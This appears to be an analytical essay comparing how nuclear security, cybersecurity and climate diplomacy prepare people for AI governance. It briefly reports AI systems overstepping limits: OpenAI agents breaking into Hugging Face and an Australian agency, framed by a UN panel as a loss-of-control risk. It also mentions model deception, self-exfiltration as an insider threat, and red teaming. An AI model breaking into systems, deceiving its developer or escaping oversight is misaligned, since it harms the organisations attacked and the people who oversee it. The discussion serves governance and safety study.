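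A second objection is that an agency can't make a state let it in. In a July 2025 letter (quoted in IAEA, 2025), the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and that a check of Iran's stock was overdue. Kelly (2026) reports in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the two sides still disagreed about access almost a year later. Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. Defenders of the model can point out that the agency may report a state to the UN Security Council when it can't verify compliance, even without proof of cheating. Other governments then decide what to do, and an AI agency would depend on them in the same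 way.

The comparison with the IAEA has another, less discussed flaw. The IAEA's full checks apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at selected sites, and the IAEA does not count their warheads. The United States and China, which lead in AI, would be in the position of the nuclear powers. For problem A, the closer precedent is therefore New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other. An IAEA-style body might still be useful for every other country. The nuclear powers offered to put their commercial plants under safeguards, which helped to reassure countries that feared a competitive disadvantage. The United States and China could similarly open some of their data centres to inspection.

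### Training in the field in 2025 and 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). An official who joined the field in 2020 may therefore never have taken part in one. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but US President Donald Trump wanted a treaty that included China. China refused, although its arsenal has grown by more than 400 warheads since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

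Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament. For now, people entering the field can learn treaty verification mostly from documents, exercises and older colleagues.

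Safeguards staff, by contrast, have plenty to do. Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, said in the IAEA's summary for 2024 that the workload would keep growing as more countries turned to nuclear power. But the agency is short of money. According to AllMind, an automated news service, an IAEA report from late 2025 put overdue contributions from member states at about €135 million and warned that payroll could be at risk.

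US government jobs have become less secure. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the government had dismissed up to 350 employees of the NNSA, which manages the nuclear stockpile, and reversed all but 28 of the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that October, the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal staff. But McAllister found that the agency needs to replace the many workers who are close to retirement, so a technically trained graduate still has a fair chance of a job there. Starting at a think tank is harder, because the MacArthur Foundation, which had been the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and nobody has fully replaced it.

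### How well nuclear security prepares people

On the six criteria, the field's greatest strength is durability, because the methods for letting an inspector see enough but not too much have hardly changed since the 1980s. Inspectors get good feedback on their work, while people who work on deterrence get poor feedback. The field offers security clearances and contacts among diplomats and defence officials, but few contacts in AI companies. How easy it is to enter depends on the employer. The NNSA needs people, the IAEA usually wants five years' experience, and treaty posts are scarce. The main drawback is that the work takes time a person could have spent learning how AI systems work.

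| Target problem | Value of nuclear training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Verified agreement between rivals | High | It covers inspections, access and negotiation, though not what chips compute |
| B. Testing and auditing AI developers | Moderate | Safety cases and site inspections carry over, but model testing does not |
| C. Fast incidents | Low | Most of the work is slow and scheduled |
| D. A technology nobody has named | Uncertain | It depends on whether the technology needs something scarce that inspectors can count |

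The high rating for problem A applies only to some jobs. Someone who designs inspections or negotiates access will learn far more that is useful for AI than someone who writes about deterrence or maintains warheads. Inspection specialists would still need to work with computer scientists early on, because the hardest parts of an AI treaty are finding hidden chips and working out what known chips are doing. Two or three years in safeguards followed by a project on verifying AI chips would probably prepare someone better than ten years in safeguards alone. The risk is that rival governments may not negotiate such a treaty for decades, if ever.

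For problem D, the nature of the technology matters more than its danger. Safeguards work because bombs need rare, radioactive material that only large facilities can produce. People trained in nuclear security would be well suited to governing a future technology with a similar bottleneck. If the technology depended instead on information that anyone could copy, or on equipment found in thousands of ordinary laboratories, a nuclear inspector would have nothing practical to count and little advantage over other officials.

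## Cybersecurity and the skill of working against an adversary

Anyone can copy software and run it on ordinary computers, so inspectors have nothing scarce to count. Cybersecurity officials therefore can't keep the means of attack out of their opponents' hands. They try to make attacks rarer, harder to carry out and easier to notice, while attackers watch what they do and adapt. Even a public warning that helps a hospital decide which computers to protect also helps criminals find targets.

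### The work on the policy side

Threat modelling means writing down who might attack, what they want and how much effort they can put in. Defenders need such a list because nobody can protect everything against everyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list Anthropic uses for its AI models. It includes criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that would invent a new attack for this one target. Officials who review such lists learn to look first for the attackers a company has left out, then ask whether the company thinks they are unlikely or too expensive to stop.

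Standards turn a threat model into rules that organizations must follow. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to fix flaws in order of real-world risk instead of severity score (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). A severe flaw on an isolated computer may now wait longer than a milder one that attackers are already using. A poorly targeted rule can hurt defenders, as security researchers feared when governments added intrusion software to the Wassenaar export-control agreement.

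Companies hold much of the evidence about attacks and hesitate to share it if doing so could get them sued. A 2015 US law gives them privacy and liability protections when they share threat data with the government and each other. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law has lapsed twice since autumn 2025, and that Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes on free speech, has held up a long-term renewal. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law now runs until 11 December 2026. The House has passed an extension to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. People who work on information sharing learn that a reliable reporting channel depends on reliable legal protections.

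Attribution means working out who carried out an attack, from evidence that the attacker may have faked. For example, Amazon reported that China-linked groups rapidly exploited React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software that became public in December 2025 (report linked in the public database GCVE, 2025). Accused governments usually deny involvement, so analysts seldom find out for certain whether they were right. Uncertain attribution also makes it hard to apply nuclear deterrence theory to cyber conflict, since a government can't threaten an attacker it can't identify.

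### One flaw, from audit to repair

PHP is a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, two flaws in it, known together as PHP2Shell, caused a worldwide emergency because they could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

One of the flaws first came up in 2024, in PHP's first outside security audit for several years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the explanation given by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months because every possible repair threatened to break other software, and nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. The security team was small and decided by consensus. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) counts one full-time employee and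 14 part-time contractors. The foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026). An official who studies this stage learns that reporting a flaw achieves little until somebody has the time and authority to choose a fix.

The flaws got serious attention only in August 2026, after AI companies reviewed the code. Over the following weeks the PHP team used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, and everyone involved keeps it secret until an agreed date. Companies that package PHP for others received the fix early so that their customers could update as soon as it came out. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a blog post by the security company Akamai, explains that people in disclosure groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from 1999 that shows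 who may know what, and when. The protocol has no legal force, and the participants are otherwise competitors. Officials who help run such a group learn to decide who needs to know a secret and to keep the cooperation of people they can't punish.

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers leaked onto online forums, along with false claims about their severity. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the sequence. About four and a half hours after the leak, the PHP team published a warning and moved the release forward by a day. A longer wait would have given attackers more time to find the flaws, while an immediate release would have left the distributors unprepared. Calif, which had reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video of a working attack. The next morning Chainguard, a distributor, released repaired software more than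 six hours early, so attackers could study the repair before most users could install it. People who handle a leak learn to choose quickly between two harmful options and to plan for leaks in advance.

The official repair came out on 21 October. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer had active support, and CISA advised owners of such systems to disconnect them until they could update. On 26 October CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the repair and check whether attackers had already got in, because the repair wouldn't remove them.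 Officials learn from cases like this that a published repair still has to be installed, and that many organisations don't know which software they run.

Nobody can easily say how well the response worked. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that by 23 October CrowdStrike, a security company, had seen many probes but no successful attacks. The emergency measures may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared. CrowdStrike's analysis somewhat supports the second explanation, because attackers would have to adapt their method to each target. An official who closed a ministry's website for a day would soon know what the closure had disrupted, but might never find out whether it prevented an attack.

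### What AI governance has borrowed

A red team attacks its own side's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. AI companies and government institutes now test models this way. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the earlier stages of a cyber exercise, such as agreeing the rules beforehand and scanning the whole system for weak points.

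Red teaming changed as it moved from cybersecurity to AI. Cyber red teams mostly look for harm to the organisation that owns the system, while AI red teams also look for harm to users and the public, and may need a psychologist or a virologist to recognise it. AI red teams have to repeat tests because a model can respond differently to the same request, and they may also have to treat the model itself as the adversary. Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams to recruit AI specialists and work as a single team. Opponents think AI is so different that cybersecurity's methods would hold it back, but Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. That is a good argument for joint teams, but it doesn't cover harm without an attacker, such as bad advice to a distressed user.

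Governments have also begun to require incident reports from AI developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm that an AI system has caused, including harm to health, property or infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
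| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

New York's law now uses California's definition. California's inclusion of deception is the bigger change from older reporting rules, because it covers a model's behaviour before anybody gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues find that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Fields other than cybersecurity also offer models for these rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses CISA's sharing programmes alongside reporting systems for transport and workplace safety. Someone from aviation safety might be just as useful in this part of AI governance as someone from cybersecurity.

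AI flaw reporting stays closer to its cybersecurity origins, but it is much less developed than software's. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and concluded that the field is "decades behind" software. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. They also found little evidence that AI developers tell competitors about a flaw, even when it probably affects both. During PHP2Shell, by contrast, rival distributors received the repair together. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including CERT, which coordinates software disclosures, and then built a tool that sends one report to several developers and agencies. People who have worked at a coordination centre like CERT would already know most of the work of coordinating AI flaw reports.

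The third borrowed practice protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers promise to secure their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Developers also lack access to governments' secret intelligence about attackers.

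In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. They assume an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls that US agencies already use, and it adapts the building rules for rooms where officials handle secret documents. It replaces the rules' references to classified information with protected models, and government clearance with a company's own vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough and suggest that companies may need government help. They also treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, although this first version has no measures specific to it.

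Someone who has run a secure government facility could apply much of the draft almost unchanged. The unfamiliar parts concern training data and hardware. Data from outside sources could carry hidden attacks into a model, for example, and nobody has a reliable way to detect them.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code that a programmer can change, but unwanted behaviour in a model often has no single cause that an engineer can find and remove. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) examines a failure caused by the interaction of outside documents, instructions, the system's permissions and the way people used it, and concludes that no change to the model alone would fix it. Some vendors have separate channels for AI reports, but these haven't settled how to fix the problems reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent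 to Product Features* (2025) asks how a data scientist who receives such a report could "patch" the model, and suggests retraining as one possible answer. Retraining takes much more work than changing a few lines of code and may introduce new faults.

This undermines the logic of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a software flaw keeps quiet for a limited time because a repair is on its way. If nobody can repair a flaw in a model, publishing it helps attackers, while staying quiet leaves the public unaware of the danger for as long as people use the model. Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure periods and several layers of protection around the model, so that a failure in one layer does less damage. Layers are less useful for models that anyone can download, because developers can't correct copies already on other people's computers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds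 that a flaw in a model can harm people who have never used it, whereas a software flaw mostly affects whoever runs the software and their customers.

Cybersecurity also has flaws that nobody can fully repair, which makes the contrast weaker than it first looks. Examples include Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and flaws in the internet's system for routing traffic between networks, which too many organisations rely on for it to be replaced. Specialists limit the damage by blocking known attacks and making new ones harder to carry out. Choosing a repair can also take years, as it did with PHP, and many users may never install it. Someone who has defended hospitals with equipment too old to update would probably adapt to AI more easily than someone whose employers could always install the latest version.

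### Incidents and jobs in 2026

AI systems now both break into computer systems and find flaws in software. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people had to establish what the models had done, tell those affected and prevent a repeat. Incident responders do this routinely, but here the intruder was a company's own product. The AI review of PHP created different work, because a tiny team suddenly had to deal with two serious flaws, one of which it had put off since 2024. If AI finds flaws faster, someone has to decide which to fix first.

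The White House (2026) set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies collect reports of software flaws and agree which ones need attention first. Business associations warned Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the protections in the 2015 information-sharing law. CISA is also building a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. That would have some cybersecurity officials working on AI governance without changing employers.

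CISA has been a poor place to learn, however. It has lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, since January 2025, and by mid-2025 almost all its senior officials had left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The cuts included probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits. A November 2025 internal memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive put the vacancy rate in key areas at about 40%. A newcomer may therefore find plenty of work but few experienced colleagues to explain it.

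The government is hiring again. On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance in September, so an applicant may need another income for months. The hiring plans also conflict with the administration's 2027 budget, which would abolish about 867 CISA posts and cut workforce development and other programmes, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. The US Tech Force, which has hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers to secure government systems, may be a better route for people who already have technical experience.

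People with security skills can also enter AI governance through AI companies and their auditors. 80,000 Hours lists information security among the fields in which deep expertise is unusually valuable for AI governance, and notes that auditors may check companies' security practices as well as their models. The group that wrote the draft weight-security standard has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies. Most of these opportunities suit experienced people. In 2020, 80,000 Hours reported that some engineers train in security inside large technology companies. It also recommended public hacking competitions as a way to start, and these let beginners show skill before they have held a job.

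Beginners also have to compete with AI, which can now do much of the work junior analysts have traditionally done, such as sorting alarms and searching for known faults. But people still notice things that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. Employers will probably want fewer people to sort routine alarms and more to investigate the cases that software can't settle. That makes the first job harder to get, because investigators used to learn by sorting alarms.

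### How well cybersecurity prepares people

| Target problem | Value of cybersecurity training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Verified agreement between rivals | Moderate | It covers deception and checking what computers do, but little treaty negotiation |
| B. Testing and auditing AI developers | High for security audits, moderate for testing models | Red-teaming carries over, but knowledge of how models fail does not come with it |
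| C. Fast incidents | High for AI-enabled attacks, moderate for pathogens | The coordination is similar, though a pathogen also needs medical knowledge |
| D. A technology nobody has named | Moderate | Disclosure and reporting are useful wherever outsiders find faults that others must fix |

For problem A, cybersecurity specialists could supply some of the expertise that nuclear inspectors lack. The draft weight-security standard requires chips that run only approved code and can prove their identity. Similar features could help inspectors check what a data centre has been computing. A joint team would be stronger than either group alone, since few security engineers have persuaded a hostile government to accept an inspection.

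For AI work, cybersecurity offers better professional contacts than nuclear security does. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. A cybersecurity official may meet such people through work, whereas an arms-control official would probably have to seek them out. But a cybersecurity specialist gives up more money by taking a government post than a nuclear inspector with few commercial alternatives does.

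Fast feedback is the field's main attraction, but people on the policy side get less of it than responders do. Within a day, the PHP team saw the effects of its October decision to bring the release forward, but it waited two years to see the consequences of its indecision in 2024. Someone who writes security standards may wait just as long and never learn which attacks the standard prevented. Anyone who wants to learn good judgment from this field should therefore spend a year or two responding to incidents before moving to policy, even if a policy job is available immediately.

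Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. SC Media's September 2026 commentary *AI has outpaced the patching clock* argues that AI has already made 15-day and 30-day patching schedules too slow. An official who had mastered those schedules would have to relearn part of the job, and knowledge of particular software goes out of date even sooner. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, has lasted for about 25 years, because competitors still need a way to share information secretly until they can act on it. For work in the 2040s, experience of running a coordinated disclosure group is more useful than expertise in the security tools of 2026.

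## Climate coordination and the skill of agreement among many parties

Climate agreements are harder to hold together than software disclosure groups, whose members all want the flaw repaired. In a climate agreement, each of nearly 200 governments benefits when the others cut emissions and it does not cut its own. Nobody can force a government to keep a climate promise, so people in this field learn to write terms that almost every government will sign, and to keep governments taking part afterwards.

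### Negotiating, counting, pricing and paying

The parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus, which is looser than unanimity. At the 2010 conference in Cancún, the chair declared the agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection. Delegates learn to judge which objections could stop a text and which a change of wording would satisfy. On the last day of the 2015 Paris conference, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". "Shall" would have created a legal duty, which the US Senate might have had to approve. The organisers changed the word and presented the change as a technical correction.

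Between conferences, officials estimate emissions, usually by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor. They rarely measure the gases directly. A country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal, at 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, reports 24 million tonnes. If a better study puts the factor at 2.2, the total falls to 22 million, even though the country burned the same amount of coal. Experts from other countries review the reports and question the methods, but they can't impose penalties or make surprise visits. Reviewers therefore become good at spotting weak data from governments that are mostly trying to comply, but get little practice at catching a government that lies. Early international reports on AI incidents or data centres would probably need the same kind of review.

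Carbon pricing gives people experience of regulating companies. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, limits total emissions from power stations and factories and requires an allowance for each tonne. Suppose an allowance costs €60. A factory that can cut a tonne for €30 does so and sells its spare allowance to one that would have to spend €90 to make the same cut. Each is €30 better off, and total emissions are the same. In the early years, governments handed out more allowances than companies needed, and by the end of 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. Regulators could repeat this mistake if they limited computing power for AI training without good figures on current use. Companies in the carbon market also choose and pay the independent verifiers who check their emissions, as AI companies do with their auditors.

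Arguments over climate finance for poorer countries are mostly about what counts as finance. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they reached that sum in 2022. Critics objected that much of the money was loans, which recipients have to repay. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Similar arguments are likely over AI, since the UN's plans for AI talks include helping poorer countries get computing power and skills.

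### How a scientific finding becomes an agreed sentence

Negotiators rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess published studies, and their findings go through several stages before governments endorse them.

A scoping meeting first drafts an outline, and governments decide what the report will cover and how much it may cost. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors. Under IPCC (2013) procedures, authors should identify competing views that have significant scientific support and describe uncertainty in a standard vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If most studies of heat deaths come from European cities, the authors have to decide whether they can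 say anything about the world as a whole.

Outside experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can see when an author has ignored a good objection.

Few ministers will read a report of more than 1,000 pages, so a smaller team, usually with two authors from each chapter, writes a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation of approval sessions, reports that the team has about two weeks to revise the draft after governments comment on it, and that delegates may receive the final version only a day, or even an hour, before the session starts.

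Approving the summary takes about five days and usually runs through the last night. Staff project the text on a screen, and delegates go through it line by line while authors on the podium explain the science. When delegates get stuck, the chair sends those who disagree into a smaller group with the authors. The authors judge whether each new wording still matches the full report, so a delegation can get a sentence made vaguer or removed but can't simply insert a claim it likes. Afterwards, governments accept the full report without discussing each line. Apart from minor editing, authors may then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024).

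Disagreement over a phrase can delay a session when the wording affects money. Bomzan's *IPCC* (2022), a report for the Third World Network, describes long arguments between richer and poorer countries over "losses and damages" during a two-week session in February 2022. In lower case, the phrase means harm from climate change. Capitalized, "Loss and Damage" refers to negotiations over who should help the victims, so the wording of a scientific finding could strengthen one side's case.

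Governments weaken some of the IPCC's findings. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, softened the summary that completed the IPCC's sixth assessment. But governments find it harder to dispute a sentence in a negotiation when their own delegates have approved it, and the IPCC regards this endorsement as a source of its authority.

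Negotiators also influence what scientists study. Limiting warming to 1.5°C became a major research subject only after governments put it in the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC for a report on it. Someone who has worked on both sides learns to ask scientists questions whose answers negotiators can use.

### What people learn in the room

Chairs learn with experience to go slowly at first and let every delegation speak, then rely on the goodwill they have earned when time runs short. This can go wrong, as it did in 2007, when one session put off its hardest passages and ran a day over. Some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had ever attended.

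Delegates can use the procedure they learn to help or obstruct negotiations. David Warrilow, who represented Britain from 1995 to 2016, knew the science and politics so well that colleagues consulted him on almost everything and often asked him to broker deals. Mohammad Al Sabban, Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator from 1990 to 2012, also knew the process thoroughly, and his delegation became known for delaying sessions with repeated objections. Both men had influence partly because they stayed for about two decades. A junior delegate on a two-year posting would learn how the rules work but would not have time to build that standing.

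The choice of delegation also affects how much practice people get. On average, 111 governments attended the sessions that approved the final summary of each assessment, but about 30 countries do most of the talking. In the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members accounted for 24% of recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Japan usually sends the largest delegation, about 15 people, but it spoke far less than India, whose delegation has averaged about three. A newcomer may therefore learn more in a small, active delegation than in a large, quiet one, provided the senior members let them speak.

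### Scientific panels for AI

AI governance has copied the idea of a scientific assessment for governments, but governments don't approve the text line by line. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared account of the evidence. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations give technical feedback only, and the writing team decides what to print. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on risks from the most capable systems and dropped subjects such as bias and copyright, partly to complement a new UN panel.

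The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and declare their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They may assess only the non-military uses of AI, and their annual report should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, a principle the IPCC also follows.

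| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Writers | Volunteer scientists nominated for each report | An independent team under a chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment on drafts | None once they have appointed the members |
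| Agreement needed | Consensus among governments | The chair and writers decide | Broad consensus among the members |
| Output by late 2026 | Six full assessments since 1990 | Two full reports and shorter updates | A preliminary report and a first short brief |

The main advantage of the newer arrangements is speed. In 2025 Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates because a single annual report was too slow for the subject (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The UN panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, five months after its members took office. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, and on 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The IPCC's two main reviews alone would normally have taken at least 16 weeks. In the panel's view, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the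 ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

The drawback is that governments have less reason to regard the findings as their own. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) affirm that they broadly agree with their preliminary report, but none has to endorse every point. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that co-chair Maria Ressa called this a cautious approach, under which a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included. The UN sent the report to all 193 member states, but they had no chance to argue over the wording, so they can more easily ignore it.

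The United States had already voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, although it had joined in adopting the founding resolution, which passed without a vote. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports the vote as 117 to 2, with Paraguay also opposed. The Inquirer quotes the American objection that international bodies on AI might come under the influence of authoritarian regimes, along with a complaint that the selection was not transparent. The UN replied that three of its bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Line-by-line approval probably would not have won the Americans over, since they had that power in the IPCC and still decided to leave.

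Climate-style drafting is likely to reach AI through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting separate from the UN's scientific panel on AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Before the high-level review of the UN's digital policies, the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are to hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" of their priorities. That review may also decide whether the panel continues. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, so both the scientific and the diplomatic work will need staff. The European Union's own scientific panel for its AI Act met in person for the first time in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

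An IPCC author would know how to weigh conflicting studies and state uncertainty plainly for a scientific panel on AI, but would find the evidence less familiar. Climate scientists can consult a large public literature, whereas AI companies hold much of what is known about their models and may have replaced a model by the time researchers publish a study of it.

### Many emitters and few developers

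Every country emits greenhouse gases, and China and the United States together account for only about two-fifths of the total. By contrast, the UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models. An agreement on training such models could start with two governments, so a climate negotiator's experience with 200 parties is less valuable than it first appears.

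Climate harm also builds up more slowly than harm from AI can. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted over many decades, so a country that misses its target one year can partly make up for it later. An AI system that escapes control or helps someone release a pathogen could do irreversible damage within days. Climate officials are used to agreements that start weak and get stronger every five years, which may be too slow to prevent an AI accident.

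The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global problems by how countries' efforts combine. In aggregate-effort problems, such as climate change, the result depends on countries' combined efforts. If countries that produce 90% of emissions halve theirs and the rest do nothing, global emissions still fall by 45%. In weakest-link problems, the result depends on the country that does least. The campaign against smallpox could not succeed until the virus had stopped spreading in every country, because one country with an outbreak could reinfect the others.

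AI accidents resemble a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one developer is careless and runs a 10% chance, the total rises to 17.8%. If the other nine then halved their risk to 0.5% each, the total would fall only to 14.0%, whereas bringing the careless developer back to 1% would return it to 9.6%.

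Climate negotiators are trained to get as many countries as possible to do something, and they often accept a modest promise to keep a government in the agreement. When everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, a modest promise from that participant could defeat the agreement's purpose. Climate finance offers a more useful lesson, which is that rich countries have good reason to pay for safeguards elsewhere if a failure there would harm them too. This is partly why rich countries helped fund smallpox vaccination in poorer ones.

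Other AI problems, such as the total amount of AI-generated fraud, depend on the sum of many countries' efforts, and some dangers may spread to more developers as training gets cheaper. Countries that build no leading models also have reasons to want a say. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that Australia's prime minister told the UN in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government agency. More than 20 countries signed an open letter asking UN members to explore an international institution for AI. US President Donald Trump told the same assembly that his country "totally rejects" global control of AI. The Center for AI Safety expects meaningful cooperation to depend on the United States and China, which have set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

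In 2014, the United States and China announced their emissions plans together, which made it easier to reach the Paris Agreement a year later. Someone who has seen how a deal between two powers becomes the basis for a wider agreement would have useful experience if the same thing happened with AI.

### Training after the American withdrawals

The United States has largely withdrawn from international climate coordination. Trump ordered it out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. American officials did not attend an IPCC planning meeting in China in February 2025, and that year the State Department closed the office that ran its climate diplomacy. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal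 notice. The government also withdrew from the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in poorer countries.

A young American can therefore no longer count on learning the work in a US delegation. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations, as well as governments, may nominate authors. Their participation matters to the IPCC too, since Americans made up 14% of the authors who drafted its summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. Carbon pricing also continues below the federal level, and in 2025 California extended its carbon market to 2045.

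Other governments still need climate staff. The European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods in 2026, which has created work on emissions data, customs rules and trade disputes. Small delegations are often short-staffed, and some countries include young delegates in their teams. Prospects for Americans could also improve, since the United States left the Paris Agreement once before, in November 2020, and rejoined three months later under a new president.

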